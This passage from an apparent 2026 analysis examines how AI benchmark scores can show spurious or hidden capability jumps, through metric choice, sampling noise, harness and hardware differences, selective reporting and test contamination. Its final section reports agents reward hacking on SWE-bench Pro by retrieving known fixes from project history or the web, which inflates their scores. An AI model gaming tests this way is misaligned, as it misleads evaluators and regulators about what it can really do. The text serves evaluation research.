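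*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, finds that metric choice explains some reported jumps but not all. According to the review, it is still an open question which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change in the mechanism inside the model.

### When only complete success counts

So far the question has been whether the model changed suddenly, but someone worried about harm may care only whether it can now finish a dangerous task.

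Suppose an attack has 20 steps and does damage only if all 20 succeed. One new model completes 18 steps where its predecessor completed 2, so its partial credit rises from 10% to 90%, but it still does no damage. Another completes all 20 where its predecessor always failed at step 19, so its partial credit rises only from 90% to 100%, but it can now do all of the damage. A trigger based on partial credit would fire for the first model and might not fire for the second.

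An all-or-nothing score would avoid both mistakes, but the finishing rate in a test does not measure the risk directly. An attacker can often try again, so a low finishing rate per attempt can be enough for an attack to succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability r, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − (1 − r)^50.

| Attempts that succeed | Chance of at least one success in 50 |
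|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 3% | 78% |
| 15% | over 99.9% |

A tester who makes ten attempts per model would probably see no successes in any of the first three rows, but a persistent attacker would usually get in in the third row. Retrying helps an attacker less when a failed attempt alerts the defenders or uses up scarce materials.

Partial success can also be harmful if a person supplies what the model lacks. A model that always gets stuck at step 19 is no threat on its own, but it could greatly help someone who can do step 19. Complete success is therefore the right measure of what a model can do unaided, but it understates what the model adds to a skilled user.

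### How an average hides a jump

Suppose a benchmark tests 100 equally weighted skills, and a model either has a skill completely or lacks it. Each skill appears at a different model size, the first at size 1, the second at size 2 and so on. A model of size 30 then scores 30% and a model of size 60 scores 60%. The plot of score against size is a straight line, even though each skill went from 0 to 100% in one step.

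Suppose skill 60 is the dangerous one. When a model grows from size 59 to size 60, its success at that skill jumps from 0 to 100%, but its average rises only from 59 to 60, the same one-point rise that each harmless skill produces. If the dangerous skill arrives early, at size 40, the average is one point above the line from size 40 through size 59 and returns to the line at size 60.

By the coin formula, a tester would need nearly 20,000 items to detect a one-point departure from the line 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Ten items that test only the dangerous skill would be enough, because the old model would get none right and the new one all ten. If the two models were equally good, that split would occur by chance once in 184,756 cases.

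A straight-line rise in the average therefore shows only that the skills didn't switch on together. If 20 of them depended on one underlying ability, they would all appear with it and the average would jump by 20 points. A capability index can hide individual jumps in the same way. When a model has results on most of the 41 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a jump on one of them changes its index value only slightly.

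Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found breakthroughs hidden this way in real training. The more separate breakthroughs there are, the better the average loss hides each one. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples whose loss fell at the same time. The groups matched the positions of the digits in the answer. Carrying a digit appeared as a group only when they also split each example's loss by the direction in which training was moving the model's weights.

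Carrying was hard to find because examples that need it also need other skills, so even the loss on a single example was in effect an average over several skills. Benchmark items have the same problem, since a programming task that needs five skills won't show when a model acquired the fourth. Kangaslahti and colleagues' method needs the model's weights at many points in training, which outside testers rarely have.

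Averaging over tokens is even more effective at hiding a jump. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a certain skill, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0 when the model acquires it. The average loss falls by 0.0005, which is hard to notice against a total of about 2. In Zhao and colleagues' 80 runs, MMLU results fell into separate groups, but losses on the model's training text formed a single smooth cluster.

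An average over seeds estimates the expected score of a run, but a developer releases one particular run. Suppose that a run has a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of acquiring a skill at five successive sizes, and that it scores 100% with the skill and zero without it. The average over many runs rises in a straight line, but a developer who trains one model per size would never see that line. The developer has a 57% chance of seeing a single leap from 0 to 100%, and about a 41% chance of seeing the skill appear and then go missing at some larger size. A leap would be real for the models the developer trained, though a competitor who used the same recipe might see it one size earlier or later.

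### Continuous measures that follow the wrong thing

A measure can also be smooth because it tracks something other than the outcome. Xia and colleagues (2023) found that on nearly all BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct option improved smoothly as models grew. Du and colleagues reply that the wrong options were becoming more probable as well. If the probabilities of the correct answer's text and of each wrong answer's text all go from 1% to 2% to 4%, the model is getting better at producing text that sounds like an answer, but it is still guessing which one is right. In Xia and colleagues' own data, the losses on correct and incorrect options separate only at the end of training.

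The gap between the correct and the incorrect options would have been a better measure. It is just as continuous, but it can't improve unless the model gets better at telling them apart. For an attack in several steps, the equivalent is the success rate at the step where attempts usually stop. An average over all steps can keep rising because success on the easy steps improves.

### One measure to predict, another to warn

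Predicting an outcome requires a measure that changes before it does. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes scoring the same models with both the all-or-nothing metric and a continuous one, fitting a curve to the continuous results from models below the threshold, and using it to predict the size at which the all-or-nothing score will rise sharply. If the prediction is right, the jump came from the scoring. If the continuous measure departs from its curve, that is evidence of a real discontinuity.

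Suppose three successive models succeed at 80%, 90% and 95% of the steps in a 32-step attack. Under the constant-chance model, they finish 0.1%, 3% and 19% of attempts. Their failure rate per step halves each time, so if the trend continues, the next model will succeed at 97.5% of steps and finish 44% of attempts. The finishing rate would then rise by 25 points without any change in the trend in skill. If the next model instead finishes 72% of attempts, its success rate per step must be about 99%. Its failure rate per step would then be a fifth of the previous model's instead of half, which is a departure from the trend.

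A continuous measure can't help predict a jump if it is also flat beforehand. On MMLU, the probability of the correct option stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to 2.2, so earlier values couldn't show when it would start to rise. When the random seed determines which training runs gain a skill, the best possible forecast is a probability that the next model will have it.

A warning needs a direct test of the dangerous task. The tester should count complete successes on the model that the developer intends to release, make enough attempts to detect a low success rate, and report the result separately from any average. This measure doesn't depend on a forecast, but it gives little notice because it rises only when the danger has arrived. It also can't show whether ability jumped. In the example, the rise from 19% to 44% makes the new model much more dangerous than its predecessor,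 but the rise is exactly on trend. A government that passed on the figure as evidence of a sudden advance would be wrong about the trend, even though the danger is real.

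## Random variation between runs and differences in the test set-up

The last example took the finishing rates as known, but a real tester has only a count of successes. Someone who makes 50 attempts with a model whose true finishing rate is 19% will usually see between 5 and 14 successes, which gives a measured rate of 10% to 28%. Scores also move when the tester changes the software or hardware around the model. A bigger test with the same set-up reduces the errors from chance but repeats the errors from the set-up.

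### Two sources of chance in a score

By the coin formula, a pass rate p on n items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Miller splits the variance, which is the square of the standard error, into two parts:

variance of the score = (V_items + V_answers/K) / n

V_items is the variance in the model's chance of success across items. V_answers is the variance of its results on a single item, averaged over all items, and K is the number of attempts per item. For pass/fail items with one attempt each, V_items and V_answers sum to p(1 − p), so the coin formula already covers both.

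A model could have a true score of 50% on each of two 100-item benchmarks, but for different reasons. On the first, it always solves the same 50 items and always fails the other 50. On the second, it has an even chance on every item. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 5 points for both. On the first benchmark, the error comes entirely from the choice of items, since another 100 items of the same kind might include 45 or 55 that the model can solve. Someone who reran that benchmark ten times would get exactly 50% each time and might conclude that the score had no error. On the second benchmark, all of the error shows up as variation between runs.

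Extra attempts per item therefore reduce only V_answers. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the items, which makes V_items 1/12 and V_answers 1/6. Two attempts per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the chance in a model's answers, even though this takes less computation than repeated attempts. At temperature zero, the model always picks its most likely next word. On a true/false test with the same even spread, it therefore always gives its more likely answer and gets each item either always right or always wrong. V_answers falls to zero, but V_items triples to 1/4, which was the sum of the two before. The score is as uncertain as before, and repeated attempts no longer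 reduce that uncertainty.

### How large a jump a test can detect

If two models each try 100 items once and score near 50%, each score has a standard error of 5 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, about 7.1 points. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the tester calls a difference real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 13.9 points.

A true difference of 13.9 points would pass that limit only half the time, because by chance the measured difference falls below it as often as above. For 80% power, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above the limit, or 2.8 standard errors in all, which is about 20 points with 100 items and 9 points with 500.

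| Items | Standard error of one score | Measured gap needed for significance | True gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many items. An analyst who compares a model with a fitted trend rather than with one earlier model also has to allow for the error in the trend.

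A test with low power also exaggerates the jumps it detects. If the new model is truly 5 points better, a 500-item test will find a significant gain only about 35% of the time, and the measured gain will then be at least 6.2 points, the smallest that counts as significant. A developer that notified others only after a significant result would therefore overstate the jump each time.

### Comparing models item by item

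These limits assume that the two scores are independent, as they would be if each model were tested on different items. When both are tested on the same items, a tester can use a method that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It counts only the items that one model solves and the other fails. If the models are equally good, each such item is equally likely to favour either of them, so the split behaves like a series of fair coin tosses.

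Suppose that the old model solves 250 of 500 items and the new one solves 275. The totals alone show a gain of 5 points, or 1.6 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large about 11% of the time. Suppose also that the new model solved 35 items that the old one failed, and failed 10 that the old one solved. If each of those 45 items were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 4,000 tries. A split of 135 to 110 would give the same totals, but chance would produce one at least that uneven about one time in eight.

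Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use this test to check whether a compressed version of a model has lost accuracy. They report detecting losses as small as 0.3%. In their typical case, the model scores 50% and compression changes whether the answer is marked correct on about 10% of items. In that case, treating the two scores as independent would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of 2.2.

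Two models from different generations have less in common than a model and its compressed copy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks, the paired difference has about the same variance as a single model's score. Pairing therefore reduces the standard error of the difference by a factor of √2 on those benchmarks. On 500 items with scores near 50%, this would lower the detectable gap from 8.9 points to 6.3.

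Miller's general formula for the detectable gap, with the same false-alarm rate and power as above, is

detectable gap = 2.8 × √((ω² + V_A/K + V_B/K) / n)

where V_A and V_B are the answer variances of the two models and ω² measures how much the gap between their chances of success varies from item to item. If one model is better by the same margin on every item, ω² is zero and only the chance in the answers remains.

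A common mistake in planning paired comparisons of two models leads people to use about half as many items as they need. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes users who take the sample size for one model's score and reduce it to allow for pairing, forgetting that the difference between two scores includes the variance of both. In its example, the correct number was about 1,028 items, but three of the five tools it compared led users who made this mistake to about half that number.

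Outsiders cannot run a paired test from two published totals. If a capability trigger is meant to rely on paired tests, it has to require developers to keep the result on every item, for old models as well as new ones.

### Sixty thousand runs on one benchmark

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run variance on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model has to fix 500 real faults in software projects. They ran each of the twelve combinations of three open models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times on the full benchmark, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

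The best and worst of the ten runs in each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, scored between 28.8% and 32.4% in one harness, and Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4% in the other. The standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Ten runs typically span about three standard deviations, but the span tends to grow with more runs, so the standard deviation is the better figure to apply to other tests.

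Temperature zero did not make the runs identical. Rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests a server processes at the same time, and a tiny difference can change a word. Two runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then the wording differed slightly, and one run searched a single file while the other searched a whole directory. The first put its change in the wrong place and failed, and the second solved the task. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) also found in *ReasonBENCH* that the variation persists at temperature zero. They ran every configuration 30 times, and on a question-answering test the best reasoning strategy beat its closest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs.

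Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, a difference far larger than the noise. A tester who switched to temperature zero for consistency would have recorded an 11-point drop even though the model hadn't changed.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement with 80% power, and 36 runs to detect a 1-point improvement. These run counts apply only to finding which agent does better on these 500 items. For DeepSWE-preview's score of 31.4%, the coin formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points, and the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 point. Differences between runs therefore made up only about a quarter of the variance. The rest came from the choice of items, and rerunning the same items can't measure it.

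### A benchmark with a second source of noise

Random variation can be much larger when a language model does the grading. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and settings. The benchmark has 95 tasks in which a model has to find and use software tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

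The grader, GPT-4.1 mini, writes a list of criteria for the task, then judges the attempt against them. Because it writes a new list every time, the same work can pass against one list and fail against another. The model under test also behaves differently from run to run. Vaghasiya and colleagues did not grade a fixed set of attempts repeatedly, so their figures don't separate variation in the grader from variation in the model. They also introduce a new benchmark, which gives them a reason to stress the weaknesses of other benchmarks.

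The spread is surprisingly large. If the 95 verdicts in a run were independent of one another, chance could produce a standard deviation of at most 4.7 points, and only if all tasks were equally hard. The measured 5.4 points could exceed this limit by luck, since 23 runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. But some tasks surely are easier than others, so the spread from independent verdicts should be well below the limit. Something may have affected many tasks in the same run, such as a tool that stopped working for an hour.

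With this much noise, two runs of the same model will differ by 10 points or more about a fifth of the time. A trigger that compared one run of an old model with one run of a new one could reliably detect a true gain only if it were about 21 points or more.

### What repetition can buy

The obvious way to reduce random variation between runs is to run the benchmark several times and average the scores. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming puzzles from the website LeetCode, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each version, which produced 15,840 graded answers.

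Repetition helped little. An unlimited number of runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that varied most, because on average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the puzzles. Random variation in the answers contributed about a third as much variance as the choice of items, whereas in Miller's worked example it contributed twice as much. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 and warn that a higher one, or puzzles of more middling difficulty, would increase the variation that repetition can remove.

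Repeated runs of the same puzzles add less information than new puzzles would. For a score of 50% on five runs of 99 puzzles, the coin formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points if all 495 results are counted as separate items. If the model always gave the same answers, the second to fifth runs would add no information, and the correct standard error would be the 5.0 points for 99 items. With the variation that Zhou and colleagues measured, it is about 4.5 points. They found that counting runs as new items made the interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about puzzles of this kind in general.

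The same interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for a claim about these 99 puzzles only, because it treated lasting differences in difficulty as luck. The tester therefore has to decide whether to make a claim about only the items tested or about others like them. The choice matters most for very small tests such as AISI's simulated networks. Ten attempts at one network show how often a model can take over that network, but they give almost no information about how often it would succeed on a different one, because the sample contains only one network.

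On this evidence, money for testing should mostly go into new items, but these can be expensive, especially if experts have to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a second run becomes worthwhile when a new puzzle costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and that five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much. They recommend two or three runs, mainly because a tester with a single run cannot tell how much of the uncertainty comes from variation in the answers.

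This appears to contradict Wang's finding that averaging over repeated answers can make a test far more sensitive. Both can be right because Zhou and colleagues studied one model's score, while Wang studied the difference between two models' scores. When two models take the same items, much of the random variation from the choice of items cancels, but the random variation in their answers doesn't.

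If V_items is 0.19 and V_answers is 0.06, close to the proportions that Zhou and colleagues measured, five runs narrow the interval for a single score by about 10%. Two such models might have chances of success with a correlation of 0.9 across the items, so that mostly the same items are hard for both. On 500 items, the detectable gap between them is then 5.0 points with one run each, 3.1 with five runs each and 2.4 with unlimited runs. Repetition helps less when the correlation is lower, as it would be if the new model succeeded on a different kind of item from the old one.

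According to Wang, if two models score near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the measured gap between them has to reach 11 points to be significant when the tester uses totals from single runs. Either pairing or averaging lowers that to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Even with good statistics, the order of many models in a ranking remains uncertain. Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models and could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs. The developers of *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, reanalysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

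### The best of ten equal models

A frontier trend uses the best score at each date, and the best score is more likely than the others to be inflated by chance. Suppose ten models have the same ability and each takes a separate test. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be 1.54 standard errors above the true value. On a 500-item test with scores near 50%, that is 3.4 percentage points.

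| Number of equal models | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The excess grows with the number of models. If developers submitted 5 equally good models one year and 50 the next, the best score would rise by about 1.1 standard errors even though the models were no better. Real models are tested on the same items, so they share some of their random error, which makes the excess smaller. It is also smaller when one model is clearly better than the rest.

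Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the excess on real leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 models and 500 items, two models tied for first at 79.2%. The researchers drew 268 items at random, with some drawn more than once, and ranked the models again on that sample. They measured how far the top model's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark, repeated this 5,000 times and adjusted the average for the smaller number of items.

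The leaders' scores were estimated to be about 0.9 points too high. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9. None of the seven would be good evidence of progress by itself, though they aren't necessarily spurious, because the estimate applies to the top position and not to any particular model. In the repeated draws, each of the two leaders came first only about 30% of the time, and the third-placed model came first 26% of the time.

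The excess varied from 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks and was over one point on seven of them. Xu and colleagues checked their correction by choosing the winner on half of the items and scoring it again on the other half. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.4 points without the correction and 0.7 points with it.

When a model sets a record score, rerunning it on the same items removes the luck in its answers but not any luck in which items were chosen, so the tester also needs new items. A retest will tend to give a lower score than the record even if nobody made a mistake.

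Developers can also create the excess on purpose. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a few companies tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best. In its simulations, the expected top score rose with the number of private versions, and a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one that had entered just once. A capability trigger has the same problem if a developer tests twenty versions of a model and reports the highest result. A trigger rule should therefore require developers to report how many versions and runs they tested, along with the score.

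### More memory, higher score

None of these methods helps if the old and new models were tested under different conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with hardware limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that a model carries out through the command line. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in its computing cluster.

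The cause was that the cluster reserved the recommended amount for each task and shut the task down as soon as it used more. A brief spike in memory could end an attempt that was going well. The leaderboard uses a different provider, which lets tasks exceed the limit temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the whole benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommendations to no limit, using the same Claude model, harness software and tasks. Fewer attempts failed because of the infrastructure at each looser setting, but the score did not rise correspondingly.

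| Setting | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | no significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

As the limits rose from strict enforcement of the recommendation to three times that level, the cluster stopped killing many attempts, but most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, however, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so more than half of the rise must have come from attempts that had not been crashing. The extra memory let the model install large software packages or run heavy tests that had been impossible under the tighter limits.

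One task asks for a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of standard data-science tools, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. The limit therefore affects scores differently depending on how a model works. A new model that tends to install large toolsets could appear to jump ahead under generous limits and show no gain under strict ones.

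The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic gave a model up to five times the baseline memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points. The effect had the same direction in several of Anthropic's own models, but the company has not rigorously tested other companies' models. Anthropic also noticed that scores seemed to change with the time of day, perhaps because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, though it has not measured this.

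Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the testers document and match the set-ups. It also recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which a task is shut down, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. This matters for a capability trigger because a company that moved its tests to a cluster with looser resource limits between two models could measure a gain of 6 points even if the new model were no better. More runs would only make the false gain look more certain.

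### Changes of harness

Hardware affects scores much less than the software that runs the agent. Epoch AI reports that switching this software changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Scores also depend on the service through which a tester reaches the model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and a standard one. Epoch AI found that some companies that host open models cut answers short or return errors, and that these faults are worse for newly released models. A score from the week of release can therefore be too low, and a retest a month later can look like progress.

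OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received very different scores under two test set-ups on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every developer, while the Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps in view. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

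Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, according to the foundation's page on that model. The like-for-like gain to GPT-6 Astra is 32.5 points, which is large. Using the 99.9% score instead would give a gain of almost 70 points, more than half of it due to the harness.

The Next Web covered the result under the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The headline is only partly fair, because a weaker model might not have reached 99.9% with the same help. Separating the effects of the model and the harness takes four measurements, with the old and new models each run in the old and new harnesses. If the old model also gains 37 points from the new harness, the improvement is in the software. If it gains nothing, the new model has an ability that the old harness did not bring out. The published scores for GPT-6 Astra provide only two of the four measurements.

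A government that wants to know what a skilled user could do with the model should look at the higher score, since a determined user would build a good harness. To find out whether progress has sped up, it needs the score from the unchanged harness.

There is evidence that using the same harness for every model need not put some at a disadvantage. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports results from a single harness for models from seven families on four programming benchmarks, with five runs each. The shared harness matched or beat the published score in 61 of the 66 cases that had one. Some published scores were below the best that developers could have achieved, so this doesn't prove that the shared harness brings out everything a model can do.

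### Several attempts, one point

A harness may also allow more than one attempt per item and count the item as solved if any attempt succeeds. This is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview's score rose from 34.4% with one attempt to 52.9% with five, though it could be expected to solve only 15.5% of the items on all five attempts. For Devstral-2, the strongest of their three models, five attempts raised the score from 63.5% to 76.2%. The largest gain in any of the twelve combinations was 24.9 points.

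An agent's one-attempt and five-attempt scores can both be accurate, but a spurious jump appears when a developer reports the old model's score with one attempt and the new model's with five. For DeepSWE-preview, this difference would add 18.5 points with no change in the model.

An outsider cannot convert between single-attempt and five-attempt scores. If every item had the same 34.4% chance of success per attempt, five attempts would solve 88% of them. The actual figure was 52.9%, because some items are solved on nearly every attempt and others almost never. The conversion depends on how difficulty varies across items, which can only be measured with repeated runs.

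### New tasks and corrected calculations

A model's score can change even when nobody is testing it any more. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, publishes a time horizon for each leading model, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of earlier models in *Time Horizon 1.1*.

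In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes. In its January table, the estimate for the same, unchanged model was 214 minutes, more than 50% higher. The table also listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, 1.5 times GPT-5's new value. An analyst who compared Opus 4.5 with GPT-5's older estimate would find a 2.3-fold increase, and might well call that a jump.

In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). In the January table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and at that pace a 20% cut equals about a month of progress. Because the correction was largest for recent models, part of any recent acceleration in the January figures came from the uncorrected calculation.

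A trigger with a fixed limit is especially sensitive to such revisions. If a government had promised to notify others when a model's time horizon passed five hours (300 minutes), Claude Opus 4.5 would have set off the trigger in January, at 320 minutes. If the full 20% correction applied to it, its horizon would have been 256 minutes in March, and the government would have had to withdraw its warning, even though the model had not changed.

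## Leaked answers, training on the test and cheating

Even with a fixed harness and many repeated runs, a benchmark score can be badly wrong if the model has access to the answers or can exploit a weakness in the test. The model may have trained on the test items or close copies of them, or it may find the answers on the web during the test. These leaks are all forms of contamination. Researchers usually call it cheating or reward hacking when a model exploits the test to earn marks without doing the task.

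### Items in the training data

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text to which they had deliberately added up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models trained on clean text. At around 100 copies, the score jumped to almost 100%.

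The loss on the test problems moved much earlier. In nearly all the models, a single copy pushed it below the estimated minimum for training on clean text, even with unlimited computing power. The score lagged because a model has to recite a long solution without error to reach the answer, so small gains in memory compound just as small gains in skill do. Larger models also gained more from the same number of copies. A developer that trains ever larger models on web text, where people keep reposting a benchmark, could therefore see scores stay flat and then jump. The figure of 100 copies probably doesn't carry over to frontier models, because they are far larger and train on far more fresh text, and fresh text weakened the effect in the experiment.

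Frontier models have seen some benchmark items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question each model about every task over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Because GPT-5 had the solution and could have revealed it, a second model checked the strongest cases for this, and staff reviewed the published examples.

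OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the problem description doesn't mention, and the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, about as much as the record had risen in the preceding six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but did not estimate how many points this added. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its probe found fewer and milder leaks. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were faulty.

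A leak like this can appear on a chart as a jump in scores at the first model whose training data are newer than the benchmark. Several developers collect text from the same websites, so their models' scores may jump at about the same time, and an analyst could mistake this for independent confirmation of a real gain.

### Close copies and practice

Developers try to filter benchmark items out of their training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a filter that drops documents with five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, and another that drops documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences match a benchmark. Anthropic also drops text that contains canary strings, markers that some benchmark authors embed so developers can recognise and exclude the benchmark's items.

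Copies in a different form still got through. Anthropic found reworded questions from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, along with official solutions and answers written by models. In one transcript, the model's incorrect working ended in the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer to the question. Anthropic warns that contamination may have inflated Opus 4.5's score of 92.77% on the 2025 AIME without tools.

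In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately included half of the questions from each of six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model, in the training of a small open model. Its average score was 47.2%, against 38.4% for the same model trained without those questions. A false gain of this size, about 9 points, is harder to recognise than a leap to 100%, because good new models often improve by as much.

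A developer can also train on public items and report a score on different ones. Anthropic's card first stated that the company had trained Opus 4.5 only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, the older version of the abstract puzzles. On 24 November 2025 Anthropic corrected the card to say that it had trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set, part of which the model may have seen, with the ARC Prize Foundation's scores on a semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on. The model scored 80.0% on the semi-private set.

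The 80.0% can't come from memorised answers, but practice on similar public puzzles may have helped. If so, comparing it with the score of a model that had no such practice would partly measure the practice. Opus 4.5 had no special training for the harder ARC-AGI-2, on which it scored 37.6% against 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so at least some of its gain on puzzles like these looks real.

### Answers found during the test

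A model that can search the web may find the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this on six medical benchmarks. On one of them, MedMCQA, the agent retrieved a page that gave the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. When it found an answer this way, it was right more than 95% of the time on most of the benchmarks, whatever their difficulty.

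Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%. They compare questions with and without a leak, assuming that the two groups are equally hard, which is doubtful. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 90.2% on questions where its searches turned up no suspicious pages and 86.1% on questions where they turned some up, perhaps because it searches longer on hard questions and so finds more such pages.

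Comparing results on the same items with and without access to the leaked answers avoids this problem. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes such a comparison on SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding product. The benchmark's tasks come from real bugs that programmers have since fixed, so the fix is often on the web or in the project's version history. Cursor had an AI model read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, with the pass/fail results hidden. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the known fix.

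Cursor then built a stricter harness that hides the project's history and blocks internet access except for software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
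| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the score rose by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by only 6.0 in the strict one, so about 60% of the apparent gain disappeared when Cursor closed the leaks. The models' ability to find leaked fixes was improving faster than their ability to write fixes, which makes the curve steeper and could be mistaken for an acceleration.

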